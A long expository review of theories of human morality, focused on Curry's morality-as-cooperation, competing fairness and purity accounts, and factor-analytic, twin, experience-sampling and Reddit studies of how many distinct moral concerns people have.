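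A more basic limitation is that the study tested only half of the theory. It tested whether people consider these kinds of cooperation good, but not whether everything people consider good is cooperation. Curry and colleagues came across rules about chastity, hard work, honesty, hospitality, purity and the wishes of gods and ancestors, but did not code them. The other 2,699 paragraphs would have been the place to look for moral rules unrelated to cooperation. *Trust and Cooperation* grants that Curry's group has made a strong case for linking ethics and cooperation, but still asks whether ethics is *only* for cooperation.

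The results don't favor Curry's theory much over its rivals. Haidt would also expect people everywhere to praise loyalty and respect for elders, and Gray would expect them to condemn theft and neglect, which hurt people. The strongest evidence for Curry's list is that bravery and property, which Haidt's foundations do not cover, turned up so widely. The results do count against extreme relativists, who hold that anything one society considers moral may be considered a vice in another.

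Curry expects societies and individuals to rank the domains differently, depending on which kinds of cooperation benefit them most. The 60-society study could not measure this. In *Morality as Cooperation, Politics as Conflict*, van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to politics, using the theory's own questionnaire. They reasoned that people who expect to gain from property rules, for instance, should moralize property and vote for lower taxes. In samples from the United States, Denmark, the Netherlands and Reddit, conservatives consistently valued deference more, as many earlier studies would predict. The researchers found no support for most of the nine hypotheses, which they attribute largely to poor measures of political views.

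### Counting words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) counted words by computer because reading thousands of paragraphs takes a long time. They listed words for the virtues and vices of each domain, such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fairness, and expanded the lists with a database of related words. They then removed many mistakes. For "member", the database gave synonyms for the male organ, and the software turned "strike break", the beginning of "strike breaker", into "strike breakfast". They applied the finished dictionary to 9,653 paragraphs on ethics, about 1.6 million words, from 256 societies. Family words were the most common, at 0.92 percent of all words, and fairness words were the rarest, at 0.04 percent. Differences between regions and between ways of making a living were small.

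To check the method, Alfano and colleagues compared its results with human readers' earlier coding of 2,436 paragraphs. The two agreed about 80 percent of the time, which is a poor result because most paragraphs don't mention any given domain. The readers had found family values in 138 paragraphs, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about family 94 percent of the time. The actual program found family values in 579 paragraphs, and only 110 of those were correct. It also found fairness in 58 percent of the original societies, compared with 15 percent for the human readers.

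Counting words also can't distinguish praise from blame, since "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. Alfano and colleagues think this is probably not a major problem, given how rarely the first study found disapproval. Still, the larger study cannot independently confirm that people everywhere approve of cooperation. It does suggest that the new societies' records discuss these topics about as often as those of the original 60.

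The paragraphs that the researchers read themselves may be the most informative part. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and admire healers instead. Others described Bedouin who were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and Greek shepherds who admired a thief clever enough not to get caught, even when he stole from them. Alfano and colleagues interpret these as conflicts between domains, in which, say, heroism outweighs property. That interpretation fits the thefts better than it fits the !Kung, who, as described, don't seem to value this kind of heroism at all.

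Curry and colleagues predict that people will condemn cooperation only when it interferes with some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. Researchers could test this if they could measure which of two forms of cooperation is larger before learning which one people favor. Without such a measure, almost any exception to the theory can be explained as a conflict between forms of cooperation.

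### Moral molecules

In 2022 Curry, Alfano and two co-authors suggested that the seven domains combine like chemical elements into "moral molecules", and so cover more of what people moralize. Seven domains make 21 pairs, and they found a familiar moral idea to match each one. Family and deference make filial piety, the respect children owe their parents. Reciprocity and heroism make honor, which requires a man to show his strength by avenging insults. Fairness and property make queuing, which divides something up on a first-come, first-served basis. Family and fairness make gavelkind, an old English custom of dividing a dead man's land equally among his sons.

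Larger combinations bring the total to 2⁷ − 1 = 127. If each element can be present, absent or violated, as property is violated in honor among thieves, the total is 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186. For someone writing down human values for an AI system, a conveniently short list of seven values would leave out which of these combinations a society uses.

The researchers found a match for all 21 pairs, but this is weak evidence because their method made matches easy to find. They thought of a candidate for each pair and then looked for an example in dictionaries and other writing, without a fixed rule for what counts as a combination. Some of the matches are loose. For example, respect for property combined with humility supposedly produces the religious beggar, who gives property up, and modesty supposedly combines humility with pride.

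The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same search would succeed with a list unrelated to cooperation. If the pairs were independent and each had a 97 percent chance of success, the search would succeed for all 21 pairs more than half the time (0.97²¹ ≈ 0.53). At 90 percent, it would do so about a tenth of the time. Nobody has measured the success rate for individual pairs, but it may be high, since Haidt's foundations also combine easily. For example, care and authority make the good shepherd, and loyalty and purity make religious orthodoxy.

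A fair test would give several lists of virtues, including arbitrary ones, to people who don't know the theory, and have other people judge the matches. The 2022 paper says that analyzing concepts this way is inexact, and recommends surveys and experiments. It also raises the question of whether people who value both family and deference are the ones who value filial piety. The answer could distinguish real molecules from mere labels.

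### Harm, strangers and cows

Bloom objects that none of the seven domains is about harm. His simplest counterexample is punching a stranger in the face, which will get a person in trouble anywhere in the world, and babies already seem to disapprove of hitting. Curry and colleagues reply that people judge harm by its effect on cooperation. In their view, people condemn assault because it is uncooperative, approve of punishment and self-defense because these support cooperation, and are neutral about some of the harm done in competition for mates or between groups.

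Harm may have moral weight of its own even though people accept some harms. Someone who hits another person needs an excuse, such as self-defense, as one would expect if harm counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. In the experiment with made-up verbs, people also condemned John more for "gishing" Mary if she cried, though they knew nothing about any cooperation between the two.

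Care for strangers raises a similar problem. Curry and colleagues leave care off the list because the word covers several behaviors with different origins, such as feeding one's baby and helping a friend who will return the favor. Pulling an unknown child out of a pond fits neither example. In the codebook, taking risks to help others counts as bravery, which might cover a rescue from a stormy sea but doesn't explain why people would condemn someone who walked past a child drowning in shallow water, where a rescue needs no courage.

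The 60-society study may contain evidence of such a concern. The third reader coded many cases of sharing as fairness, but Curry and Mullins excluded them because sharing counted as fairness only if it settled or prevented a dispute. They report "ample praise" for sharing and generosity, but often could not tell whether the recipients were relatives, group members, friends or people in general. If some of the sharing was with people in general, Curry and Mullins excluded the best evidence for a concern that the theory lacks.

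Animals are even harder for the theory to explain, since most of them cannot return a favor or join a group. Both the Indians and the Americans interviewed by Shweder's team condemned a man who kicked a sleeping dog. People seem to object to such cruelty for the dog's sake, rather than because it shows that the man would be a bad partner, as Curry could argue.

For sex, by contrast, Curry and colleagues have an explanation from every domain. Incest harms the family's offspring, adultery breaks an agreement, eloping defies one's elders, and seducing someone's partner resembles theft. Some of these explanations are convincing. But Bloom had also mentioned a man caught having sex with a pig, and they say this signals that he cannot attract a mate. People might pity him or laugh at him for that, but his failure to attract a mate hardly explains their outrage.

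Robert Kurzban and Kristopher Smith pointed to the Hindu ban on killing cows as a rule that has nothing to do with cooperation and can cause great suffering. Curry and colleagues suggest that Hindus may see the cow as a mother, a symbol of their group, a benefactor who deserves gratitude, or a sign of wealth. Having four explanations of one rule is not much better than having none until someone tests them against each other. Rai and Fiske had the same difficulty with the My Lai massacre.

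Smith and Kurzban also observe that people refuse to kill one person to save five, although saving five looks like the more cooperative outcome. Curry and colleagues answer that evolved strategies are simple conditional rules, which sometimes give bad results. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) address the same puzzle with evolutionary game theory in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, relating rigid rules to a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. A rule that gives worse results in some cases could still be worth having if it is harder to abuse. Smith and Kurzban's other example, the ban on selling kidneys, is harder to explain this way because they think it is really based on the sacred value of the human body.

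Purity is the other large gap. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticizes the theory for neglecting disgust. Curry and colleagues predict that people moralize disgust only when avoiding something solves a cooperative problem. Leaving a corpse in the street endangers the neighbors, so people have rules against it, whereas refusing rotten food is sensible but not a moral matter. This prediction is testable, and it implies that people will care less about how someone treats a corpse on a deserted island.

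### Morality as fairness between partners

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber proposed a more unified theory in 2013. They think morality is fundamentally about fairness, and that it evolved because people choose whom to cooperate with. Suppose two equally skilled fishers need each other to handle a boat, and together they catch 12 fish. If one offers the other only 4, the other can leave and find a partner who offers 6. If one offers 8, they give away more than they need to. So when everyone has equally good alternatives, people settle on equal splits, and if one fisher contributes more, that fisher gets a larger share. People also prefer partners who are fair when nobody is watching. The best way to seem like such a person may be to actually care about fairness, and this is how the theory explains a real moral sense arising from self-interest.

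This account explains the drowning child case better than Curry's does. Baumard, André and Sperber treat helping as a kind of mutual insurance, in which everyone gains if people help those in great need when they can do so easily. That explains why people feel obliged to pull a child from a pond but not to give away everything they own. But the account explains family values less well. It separates parental love from morality, yet people condemn parents who neglect their children, and a baby cannot look for another partner.

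Jesse Graham asked how the theory would extend from economic games to the rest of moral life, including loyalty, authority and purity. A theorist could describe betrayal as a kind of unfairness, because traitors have taken the group's benefits without contributing their share. Purity is harder to explain this way, because it is much less clear whom someone cheats by eating a forbidden food alone.

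Some evidence also suggests that people are less impartial than the theory implies. Asao and Buss, in *The Tripartite Theory of Machiavellian Morality*, argue that moral decisions depend on existing relationships, reputation and how dangerous the other person would be in a fight. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. That player thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split fairer. Defenders of Baumard's theory can reply that both players still appealed to fairness, and that self-interest only affected which version they chose. But partner choice leads to fair splits only if people are free to leave. Slaves and serfs usually were not, yet they and some of their contemporaries found their treatment unjust, and the theory has to explain why. Perhaps the moral sense evolved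 among people with more freedom and still reflects their standards.

### Purity as training in self-control

In 2023, Léo Fitouchi, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard extended the cooperative approach to purity. They wanted to explain puritanical morality, which condemns drunkenness, gluttony, casual sex, masturbation and idleness, and praises fasting, modest dress and regular prayer. Cooperation requires self-control, because people have to resist the temptation to cheat, hit someone or sleep with a friend's spouse. Fitouchi and his co-authors propose that people believe indulgence weakens self-control and discipline strengthens it. On this account, people moralize even pleasures that don't seem to involve cooperation, such as gluttony that takes no one else's food, because they expect those who indulge to become worse neighbors, spouses and partners.

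The theory can work even if the belief is false, as long as people hold it. Temperance campaigners in the 19th century did argue that drink made men beat their wives and spend their wages. The theory also fits the rule in Bhubaneswar against widows eating "hot" foods such as fish. It fits the rule about the eldest son's haircut much less well, because getting a haircut is little temptation.

The same is true of DiMaggio and colleagues' example of rolling in urine. Food taboos are also hard to explain this way, because many forbid one meat and allow another that is just as tasty. Fitouchi and his co-authors can answer that they set out to explain puritanical rules, not everything psychologists call purity. If so, their theory covers self-control and part of sexual morality, but most of the other meanings of purity need other explanations.

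Self-control can also help people do wrong. A careful poisoner needs more of it than a drunk who starts a fight, so it is not obvious that people should always trust the disciplined. But people might still trust them if ordinary wrongdoing is mostly impulsive.

The theory is closer to Gray's than it first appears. If people condemn drinking because they expect it to lead to broken promises and violence, they are perceiving an indirect harm. Researchers could test both theories by describing a new drug that gives intense pleasure but causes no intoxication, habit or loss of self-control. If people who believed the description condemned the drug as strongly as alcohol, their objection would not depend on self-control, which would count against the theory. If they also saw no other harm in the drug, the result would count against Gray's theory too.

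## How many factors moral questionnaires show (2011–2026)

Haidt's and Curry's theories both imply that people's moral concerns vary somewhat independently. If loyalty and authority are separate foundations, some people should care a lot about their group but little about obeying its leaders. If fairness and reciprocity are separate, as Curry thinks, some people should be strict about returning favors but relaxed about equal shares. Psychologists have written questionnaires for both theories and used factor analysis to estimate how many dimensions the answers vary along. Their estimates range from one to seven, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of method and questions.

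### How factor analysis counts

Factor analysis starts from correlations between answers. If people who value obedience to parents also tend to value respect for elders, an analyst can suppose that one unobserved variable, a factor, influences both answers. An answer's loading measures how closely it follows the factor. If two answers load at 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor and share nothing else, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The analyst looks for a few factors that reproduce all the correlations in this way.

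The right number of factors can be ambiguous even when the data are clear. Suppose a questionnaire has six scales, each with a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at 0.5. The total variance is 6. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scales in which the squared weights add up to 1, and the first component is the one with the largest variance. Here it weights all six scales equally. The plain sum of the scores has 6 variances of 1 and 30 covariances of 0.5, so its variance is 6 + 30 × 0.5 = 21. Scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 divides this by 6, which gives 3.5, known as the first eigenvalue. One component thus accounts for 3.5/6, or 58 percent, of the variance. The remaining 2.5 units are split equally among five other components, which describe how a person's scores differ from one another, such as caring more about loyalty than about equality.

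These data can be described as having one factor or six, and nothing favors two, three or four. An analyst using parallel analysis, which keeps only the components larger than those in random numbers, would normally keep one. A single factor on which every scale loads at 0.71 would also reproduce every correlation, since 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. But it would leave half of the variance in each scale unexplained, and not all of that half is noise. If a scale's reliability (the share of its variance that is not noise) is 0.8, the unexplained half consists of 0.2 noise and 0.3 real variance that the other five scales do not measure. An analyst who started with the individual questions would probably find six factors, because questions from the same scale would correlate more closely with each other than with the rest.

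Measurement error also makes two scales correlate less strongly than the concerns they measure. If both scales have a reliability of 0.8, a correlation of 0.5 between their scores implies a latent correlation of 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.63. The correlation of 0.88 that Zhang and colleagues give for authority and loyalty is almost certainly latent, so it should be compared with 1 rather than with a scale's reliability. Scores on two scales can hardly correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In two samples that Atari and colleagues tested with the original questionnaire, the reliabilities of these two scales were 0.79 and 0.78 in one and 0.84 and 0.81 in the other, which limits the correlation between scores to about 0.78 and 0.82, respectively.

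### Fit and invariance

In an exploratory analysis, the analyst lets the data suggest the factors. In a confirmatory analysis, the analyst decides in advance which questions belong to which factor, and then checks how well this model reproduces the correlations. The most common measure of success is the comparative fit index (CFI), which compares the model with a baseline in which no two answers are related:

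CFI = 1 − (χ² − df of the model) / (χ² − df of the baseline)

Here χ² measures the distance between the predicted and observed correlations, and df is the number of ways in which the model could have been wrong. The best possible CFI is 1, and researchers usually ask for at least 0.90, or 0.95 if they are stricter. They also use two measures of error, the RMSEA (ideally no more than 0.06) and the SRMR (no more than 0.08).

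Measurement invariance comes in degrees. The weakest kind requires only that the same questions group into the same factors in every country. A stronger kind also requires equal loadings, so that a question about chastity, for example, is as closely tied to purity in Ireland as in Egypt. To compare national averages, researchers also need equal intercepts, meaning that people with the same level of concern give the same answer on average wherever they live. If Egyptian schools put special emphasis on chastity, an Egyptian might rate it higher than an Irish person who is equally concerned about purity, and comparing averages would exaggerate the difference in purity.

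### Five factors, or two, or seven

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Haidt's group published in full in 2011, has 30 questions. Half ask how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong, and half ask how far people agree with a moral statement. In the original analysis, a five-factor model fitted better than a one-factor model or a two-factor model that separated the individualizing and binding foundations. But *Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019) points out that the improvement was small, and that none of the five-factor models had a comparative fit index (CFI) above 0.88. An exploratory analysis of the same answers had suggested two factors. In later studies, the five-factor model's CFI was 0.88 in Italy, 0.83 in New Zealand, 0.78 in Turkey, and only 0.68 in Sweden and South Korea.

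A test published in 2020, which used a 20-question version in 27 countries, mostly with students, had worse results. In each of the first nine countries, the five-factor model implied that at least two of the factors had a correlation above 1. That is impossible, and usually means that a model has more factors than the data can support. The questions came in a fixed order, which may have made neighboring answers more alike, and a longer questionnaire might have done better. However, two questionnaires on other subjects did better with the same participants. Atari and colleagues accept the conclusion that this version of their questionnaire lacked the invariance needed to compare countries.

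Others looked for a better model. Harper and Rhodes, in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, used a large sample of British voters and suggested that two factors, compassion and traditionalism, might account for the answers. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, used five studies with 11,496 participants. They kept care and fairness but divided the three binding foundations into five: loyalty to one's clan, loyalty to one's country, hierarchy, purity and sanctity. Above these seven they put the two broad individualizing and binding factors, and they added a general factor that could reflect acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with questionnaire items whatever they say. Because the model describes the answers with one, two and seven factors at different levels, it does not settle on a single number.

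The five foundations fitted the data poorly in earlier studies partly because of the questionnaire's format. Someone might rate every consideration "very relevant" but agree with only some moral statements, which would make the relevance answers correlate with each other for reasons unrelated to any foundation. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) used a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on both a foundation and the type of question. Across five samples with 464,229 participants, this model kept the five foundations and fitted much better than models that ignored question type. It also changed how strongly the foundations correlated with people's attitudes and moral decisions, so some earlier findings about those links partly reflected the format. Wormley and colleagues leave open what, if anything, the factors for the two question types mean.

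### Thirty-six new statements

Atari and colleagues dropped the relevance format. They wrote 116 statements covering six foundations, with fairness split into equality and proportionality, and cut the list to 50 after testing it in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. In their main study, they gave the 50 statements to 3,902 people in 19 other nations, about 205 from each. They removed 14 statements that did not belong clearly to one factor, leaving six for each foundation.

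The six-factor model had a CFI of 0.979 in the pooled data when each statement could load on every factor. The CFI was 0.896, just below the usual minimum, when the researchers fitted the model to all 19 nations at once and let each statement load only on its own foundation. The other two measures of fit were acceptable. The researchers had used the same answers to choose the statements, which gives the model an advantage it would not have with new participants. Even so, 0.896 across 19 nations is a clear improvement on the original questionnaire, which often did worse in a single country.

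Loadings were almost entirely invariant, but intercepts were less so. Atari and colleagues allowed up to 25 percent of intercepts to differ between nations. The share was lowest for care, at 5.3 percent, and just under the limit for loyalty, at 24.6 percent. Purity exceeded the limit, at 39.5 percent, mostly because of unusual answers from Argentina and Chile. The nations' average scores also differed most on purity, from 2.51 out of 5 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt. A gap that large is unlikely to come entirely from the wording. But the similar averages in Argentina (2.60) and Japan (2.63) do not show that people there care equally about purity.

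The loadings also indicate that the purity factor mostly measures sexual morality, although the foundation is supposed to cover contamination and degradation of every kind. Statements valuing chastity and virginity loaded at 0.84 and 0.79, and one about unease at a harmless sexual fetish loaded at 0.48. Statements about foul language, natural medicines and treating the body as a temple all loaded below 0.30, and the temple statement was more closely tied to authority. This supports Gray's complaint that "purity" lumps together several concerns, but not the view that they all reduce to harm, since the sexual statements formed a factor separate from care.

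Atari and colleagues also analyzed the six scale scores, using a network method that groups strongly linked scales. They found one group in 16 nations and two in Ireland, New Zealand and Peru. The individualizing and binding foundations formed separate groups in American data, but this pattern was evidently not universal. As in the example of six equally correlated scales, analyzing the questions gave six factors, while analyzing the scale scores usually gave one group. Haidt's side can therefore cite the six factors, and a monist the single group, without misreporting the data.

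### Equality against merit

The case for splitting fairness into equality and proportionality depends on the two being only weakly related. Their average correlation across the 19 nations was 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. In a later study, mostly of Americans, it was 0.02. Political differences also support the split, since people on the left scored higher on equality and people on the right scored higher on proportionality. The original fairness scale correlated with both new ones, at 0.33 for equality and 0.20 for proportionality, so it had mixed two concerns that often conflict.

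The positive correlation between equality and proportionality is odd, given how the statements are worded. One equality statement says the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money. A proportionality statement says that harder-working people should end up with more. Someone could value both equality and merit in general, but it is hard to see how both statements could describe the same person extremely well. One would expect a negative correlation, unless some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Agreement means more concern on all 36 statements, so this tendency would raise every correlation. The high correlation in the Emirates could reflect a different idea of fairness, or just a stronger tendency to agree.

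Atari and colleagues report that equality and proportionality are more independent of each other in nations culturally closer to the United States. The supporting correlation is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.32, which is too imprecise to rule out chance.

### Almost one factor in Ghana

Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, tested the revised questionnaire on 1,049 trainee teachers at a Ghanaian university and compared four models.

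| Model | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six factors | 0.980 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| Six factors grouped under two broader ones | 0.978 | 0.044 | 0.053 |
| Two factors | 0.958 | 0.060 | 0.063 |
| One factor | 0.956 | 0.062 | 0.064 |

The six-factor model fitted best, but even the one-factor model passed the strict threshold for the CFI and barely missed the one for the RMSEA. The CFI scores are so close because the formula compares each model's excess of χ² over df with that of a baseline model. The excess was about 2,400 for the one-factor model and about 1,100 for the six-factor model, but the figures imply roughly 55,000 for the baseline. Wild and colleagues also used an estimation method that suits answers bunched at one end of a scale but tends to produce higher CFIs than the method behind the usual thresholds. The high scores are therefore better evidence that the answers were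 correlated than that any particular number of factors is right.

Wild and colleagues concluded that their data supported the six foundations but not the two broader groups, individualizing and binding, because the latent correlation between those groups was 0.97. Five of the foundations loaded above 0.90 on their broader factor, while equality loaded at 0.41. Multiplying along the paths gives an expected correlation of 0.79 or more between care and loyalty (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.90), but only about 0.4 between equality and loyalty. This suggests that these trainee teachers differed mainly in how much they valued equality and how much they valued the other five foundations as a whole.

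Care and loyalty may still be separate concerns in Ghana. The averages for care, loyalty and authority were all at least 4.2 out of 5, so many participants scored near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to tell the concerns apart. The purity scale also had low reliability, at 0.58. Wild and colleagues suggest that the statements may miss principles that matter in Ghanaian culture, such as those of the Akan, the country's largest ethnic group, who stress a person's obligations to the community, including its ancestors.

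According to Wild and colleagues, a Turkish study also supported six factors. Another study, with American and British participants, supported six factors too but separated loyalty to a group from loyalty to a nation. There were already signs of this split in the loadings from the 19 nations, where three statements about loyalty to one's country loaded between 0.70 and 0.83 on the loyalty factor, while one about loyalty within a sports team loaded at 0.10.

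### Seven factors for cooperation

Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa wrote their own questionnaire to test whether the seven cooperative domains are distinct. They used the same two formats as the foundations questionnaire, relevance and agreement, and wrote 154 questions. After giving these to 1,392 British adults, they kept the three best questions for each domain in each format. They then gave these 42 questions and the original foundations questionnaire to 469 Americans. An earlier sample of 1,042 British adults had answered only the foundations questionnaire. The table shows how many factors parallel analysis found in each case.

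| Sample | Questionnaire | Relevance questions | Agreement questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,392 British adults | Cooperation | 7 | 7 |
| 1,042 British adults | Foundations | 3 | 5 |
| 469 American adults | Cooperation | 7 | 5 |
| 469 American adults | Foundations | 2 | 4 |

The same 469 Americans' answers produced seven, five, four or two factors, depending on which questions the analysts looked at. Even the matches with the theories are weaker than they look. The British answers to the foundations questionnaire produced five factors, but these were not Haidt's five, and one consisted of a single question about gender roles. In the five-factor result from the Americans' answers about cooperation, group loyalty and reciprocity formed one factor, and heroism and deference formed another.

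Curry and colleagues conclude that their seven-factor model succeeds where Haidt's five-factor model fails. Their questionnaire did produce cleaner factors and more reliable scales than Haidt's foundations questionnaire. In the British sample, the three agreement questions about fairness in Haidt's questionnaire had a reliability of just 0.28 and, unsurprisingly, did not form a factor. But Curry and colleagues had chosen their final questions partly for how well each correlated with others from the same domain, a normal practice that also makes distinct factors more likely. Good questions about seven different foods would also produce seven factors, but that would not show that people have seven separate mechanisms for eating.

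The model also did less well when the two formats were combined. If each domain is one concern, both kinds of question should measure it, but the model that assumed this fitted poorly. The best model had fourteen factors, one for each domain in each format. The two factors for a domain were usually related, but those for fairness and property had little in common. For example, people who said that theft was highly relevant to right and wrong were not especially likely to endorse the statements about property.

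Curry and colleagues predicted that care and purity would not form distinct domains, since neither corresponds to a single type of cooperation. They cite as support that care merged with fairness in the foundations questionnaire. Yet that questionnaire also failed to separate loyalty from authority, which their theory treats as distinct. If poor questions explain that failure, they could also explain why care merged with fairness. Care and purity did form separate factors in the revised foundations questionnaire, which has better questions. Curry's questionnaire could not have detected either factor because it has no scale for them, and the foundations questionnaires have none for heroism or property. Atari and colleagues acknowledge that several other candidate foundations, including liberty, honor and honesty, lack good cross-cultural measures.

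The participants also rated purity as relevant to morality, which Curry and colleagues admit contradicts their theory. But in 10 of 14 comparisons, their questionnaire was better than the foundations questionnaire at predicting how often the Americans said they had done various cooperative things in the past year. The foundations questionnaire was much better at predicting how highly people valued being devout.

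### What twins add

Twin studies can test whether genetic differences contribute to differences in moral concerns. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.40 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.25, a simple estimate of heritability is twice the difference, or 30 percent. Growing up in the same family would account for the other 10 points of the identical twins' correlation, and individual experience and noise would account for the remaining 60 percent. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, a twin study of how people respond to injustice, states that genes typically account for 30 to 60 percent of the variation in psychological traits and shared environment for less than 15 percent.

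In 2016 Kevin Smith and colleagues reported that moral foundations were neither heritable nor stable over time in a sample of Australian twins. Haidt's side replied on the website for his book The Righteous Mind that the very short questionnaire the twins had answered around 2008 was too poor to measure the foundations. The researchers used a better one about two years later. That leaves only one usable measurement, and stability cannot be judged from one. A noisy questionnaire also lowers estimates of heritability, because noise makes identical twins look less alike. If genes explain 40 percent of the real differences in a moral concern, but half of the variance in a scale is noise, the scale's heritability will be only 20 percent.

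*Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, published in 2020, returned to the question. Its abstract describes the 2016 study as the only direct test published until then, and the article used moral dilemmas as another measure of moral judgment. The researchers also reanalyzed the foundations data in ways meant to produce high heritability estimates, for example by dropping questions on which fraternal twins were at least as similar as identical ones. The estimates were still at most 14 percent for the shorter questionnaire and 24 percent for the longer one, and models with no genetic influence fitted just as well.

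Research on the cooperative domains has had more positive results. Health & Medicine Week (2024) summarized a preprint on the seven domains in a large sample of twins. The researchers found several heritable influences on moral values, and models with fewer than seven factors did not fit well. They also needed a general factor that affected all seven domains, but its heritability was not statistically significant, and they suspected that it reflected response bias, such as acquiescence. If so, a single factor underlying all the answers may not be evidence of a single moral concern, which is also a reason for caution about the results from Ghana.

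Separate genetic influences are better evidence for distinct concerns than correlations alone, because they suggest that the scales differ in their causes, not just their wording. But those causes may not be moral mechanisms. A heritable taste for risk could make people value bravery, and heritable differences in religiosity could affect what they say about chastity.

Heritability is also weak evidence for or against a concern being innate in Haidt's sense, meaning part of a first draft that all humans share. Genes give nearly everyone two eyes, yet the heritability of the number of eyes is close to zero, because most people with only one eye lost the other to injury or disease.

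### Differences between people and processes inside them

The same problem affects all factor analysis of questionnaires. Factor analysis accounts for differences between people, so something that does not vary between them cannot produce a factor. In the invented case of Ana and her neighbor, a survey of their town would show two dimensions because people there differ in two ways, but it would not reveal the single process behind all their judgments.

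Separate processes can also look like one factor. If strict parents teach their children to take obedience, chastity and patriotism seriously, and relaxed parents teach none of these, adults who score high on one will tend to score high on the others, even if each concern has its own triggers and emotion.

Two traits can be positively correlated across people but negatively correlated within one person. People who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes, because they have had more practice, but any one of them will make more mistakes by speeding up. Similarly, people who value loyalty may also tend to value fairness, while each of them finds that the two conflict when a friend asks for a job. A positive correlation in a survey does not show how someone resolves that conflict.

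The questionnaires also ask about general values, which people do not always act on. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* examines this gap using both the foundations and the cooperation questionnaires. To count the processes in one person's mind, researchers would need many judgments from that person about acts in which harm, disloyalty and impurity vary separately.

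## Brains, everyday conflicts and language models (2014–2026)

Someone can agree on a questionnaire that loyalty matters and still think only about harm when judging a neighbor. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that doesn't depend on which general statements people endorse. They have recorded moral events in daily life, studied what a single act reveals about a person, scanned brains, and examined language models trained on human writing.

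### Moral events by phone

*Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014) used experience sampling, prompting 1,252 American and Canadian adults on their smartphones five times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour, and described any such act in their own words. Of the 13,240 replies, 29 percent reported one.

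The researchers then sorted the descriptions by topic. Care or harm accounted for 50.6 percent, fairness for 13.9, honesty for 12.8, authority for 5.6, purity for 5.2, loyalty for 4.8, self-discipline for 3.8 and liberty for 3.3. Haidt's original five foundations covered 80 percent of events, but the researchers had to add honesty and self-discipline to cover the rest.

A pluralist would expect several kinds of event, and a harm theorist would expect people to see harm in almost every wrong. The percentages don't show which view is right, because each event went into only one category, so a lie that hurt someone might count only as dishonesty. Good deeds, such as helping someone, also made up much of the figure for care. The study is more useful for judging whether the pluralist lists are complete. Honesty came up more than twice as often as loyalty, authority or purity, yet it isn't one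 of Haidt's foundations, and Curry's group didn't code it in the 60 societies.

Liberals mentioned fairness, liberty and honesty more often than conservatives did, and loyalty, authority and purity less often. This matches the questionnaire findings, but Hofmann and colleagues describe the real-world differences as a matter of nuance. How often an event happens is also a poor measure of how much people care about it. Few people see a grave desecrated, for example, but those who do may remember it for years.

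In a follow-up, *Moral punishment in everyday life*, Hofmann, Brandt and colleagues found that people wanted to punish a wrongdoer less if they were close to that person, and more if they were close to the victim. Relational models theory predicts that relationships will matter, but a harm theorist can say that a friend's suffering is simply easier to see.

### Strangers' verdicts on Reddit

Users of the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" describe a conflict they were involved in, and strangers say who was in the wrong. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), including Kurt Gray, used the forum to draw up a list of moral problems without starting from an existing theory. Three team members read about 500 posts and identified 29 types of dilemma. More than 1,200 online participants then used these types to label 5,090 posts, and a language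 model trained on their answers labeled all 369,161 posts in the dataset. A post could belong to several types.

The team grouped the types into six themes: fairness and proportionality, feelings, harm and offense, honesty, relational obligation, and social norms. These themes are not comparable to Haidt's six or Curry's seven. The researchers grouped types by similarity of meaning and deliberately avoided factor analysis, because types with similar meanings, such as intentional and accidental harm, may rarely occur in the same story.

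Problems of relational obligation were the most common. In 44 percent of posts, someone did something that another person in the relationship disapproved of, and in 24 percent, someone failed to do what the other person expected. These figures fit Rai and Fiske's view that morality regulates relationships, but the definitions are so broad that almost any quarrel between people who know each other would meet one of them.

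Yudkin and colleagues measured condemnation as the share of verdicts against the person who had acted, giving more weight to comments that other readers had endorsed. The average was 31 percent.

| Type of dilemma | What the person may have done | Verdicts against them |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Cheated someone who trusted them | 45.3% |
| Misrepresentation | Lied deliberately | 43.2% |
| Judgmentalness | Passed judgment on someone | 42.7% |
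| Intentional harm | Hurt or offended someone on purpose | 39.2% |
| Unintended harm | Hurt or offended someone by accident | 34.7% |
| Private emotion | Had an inappropriate feeling that nobody knew about | 28.1% |
| Relational omission | Failed to do what someone expected | 23.6% |

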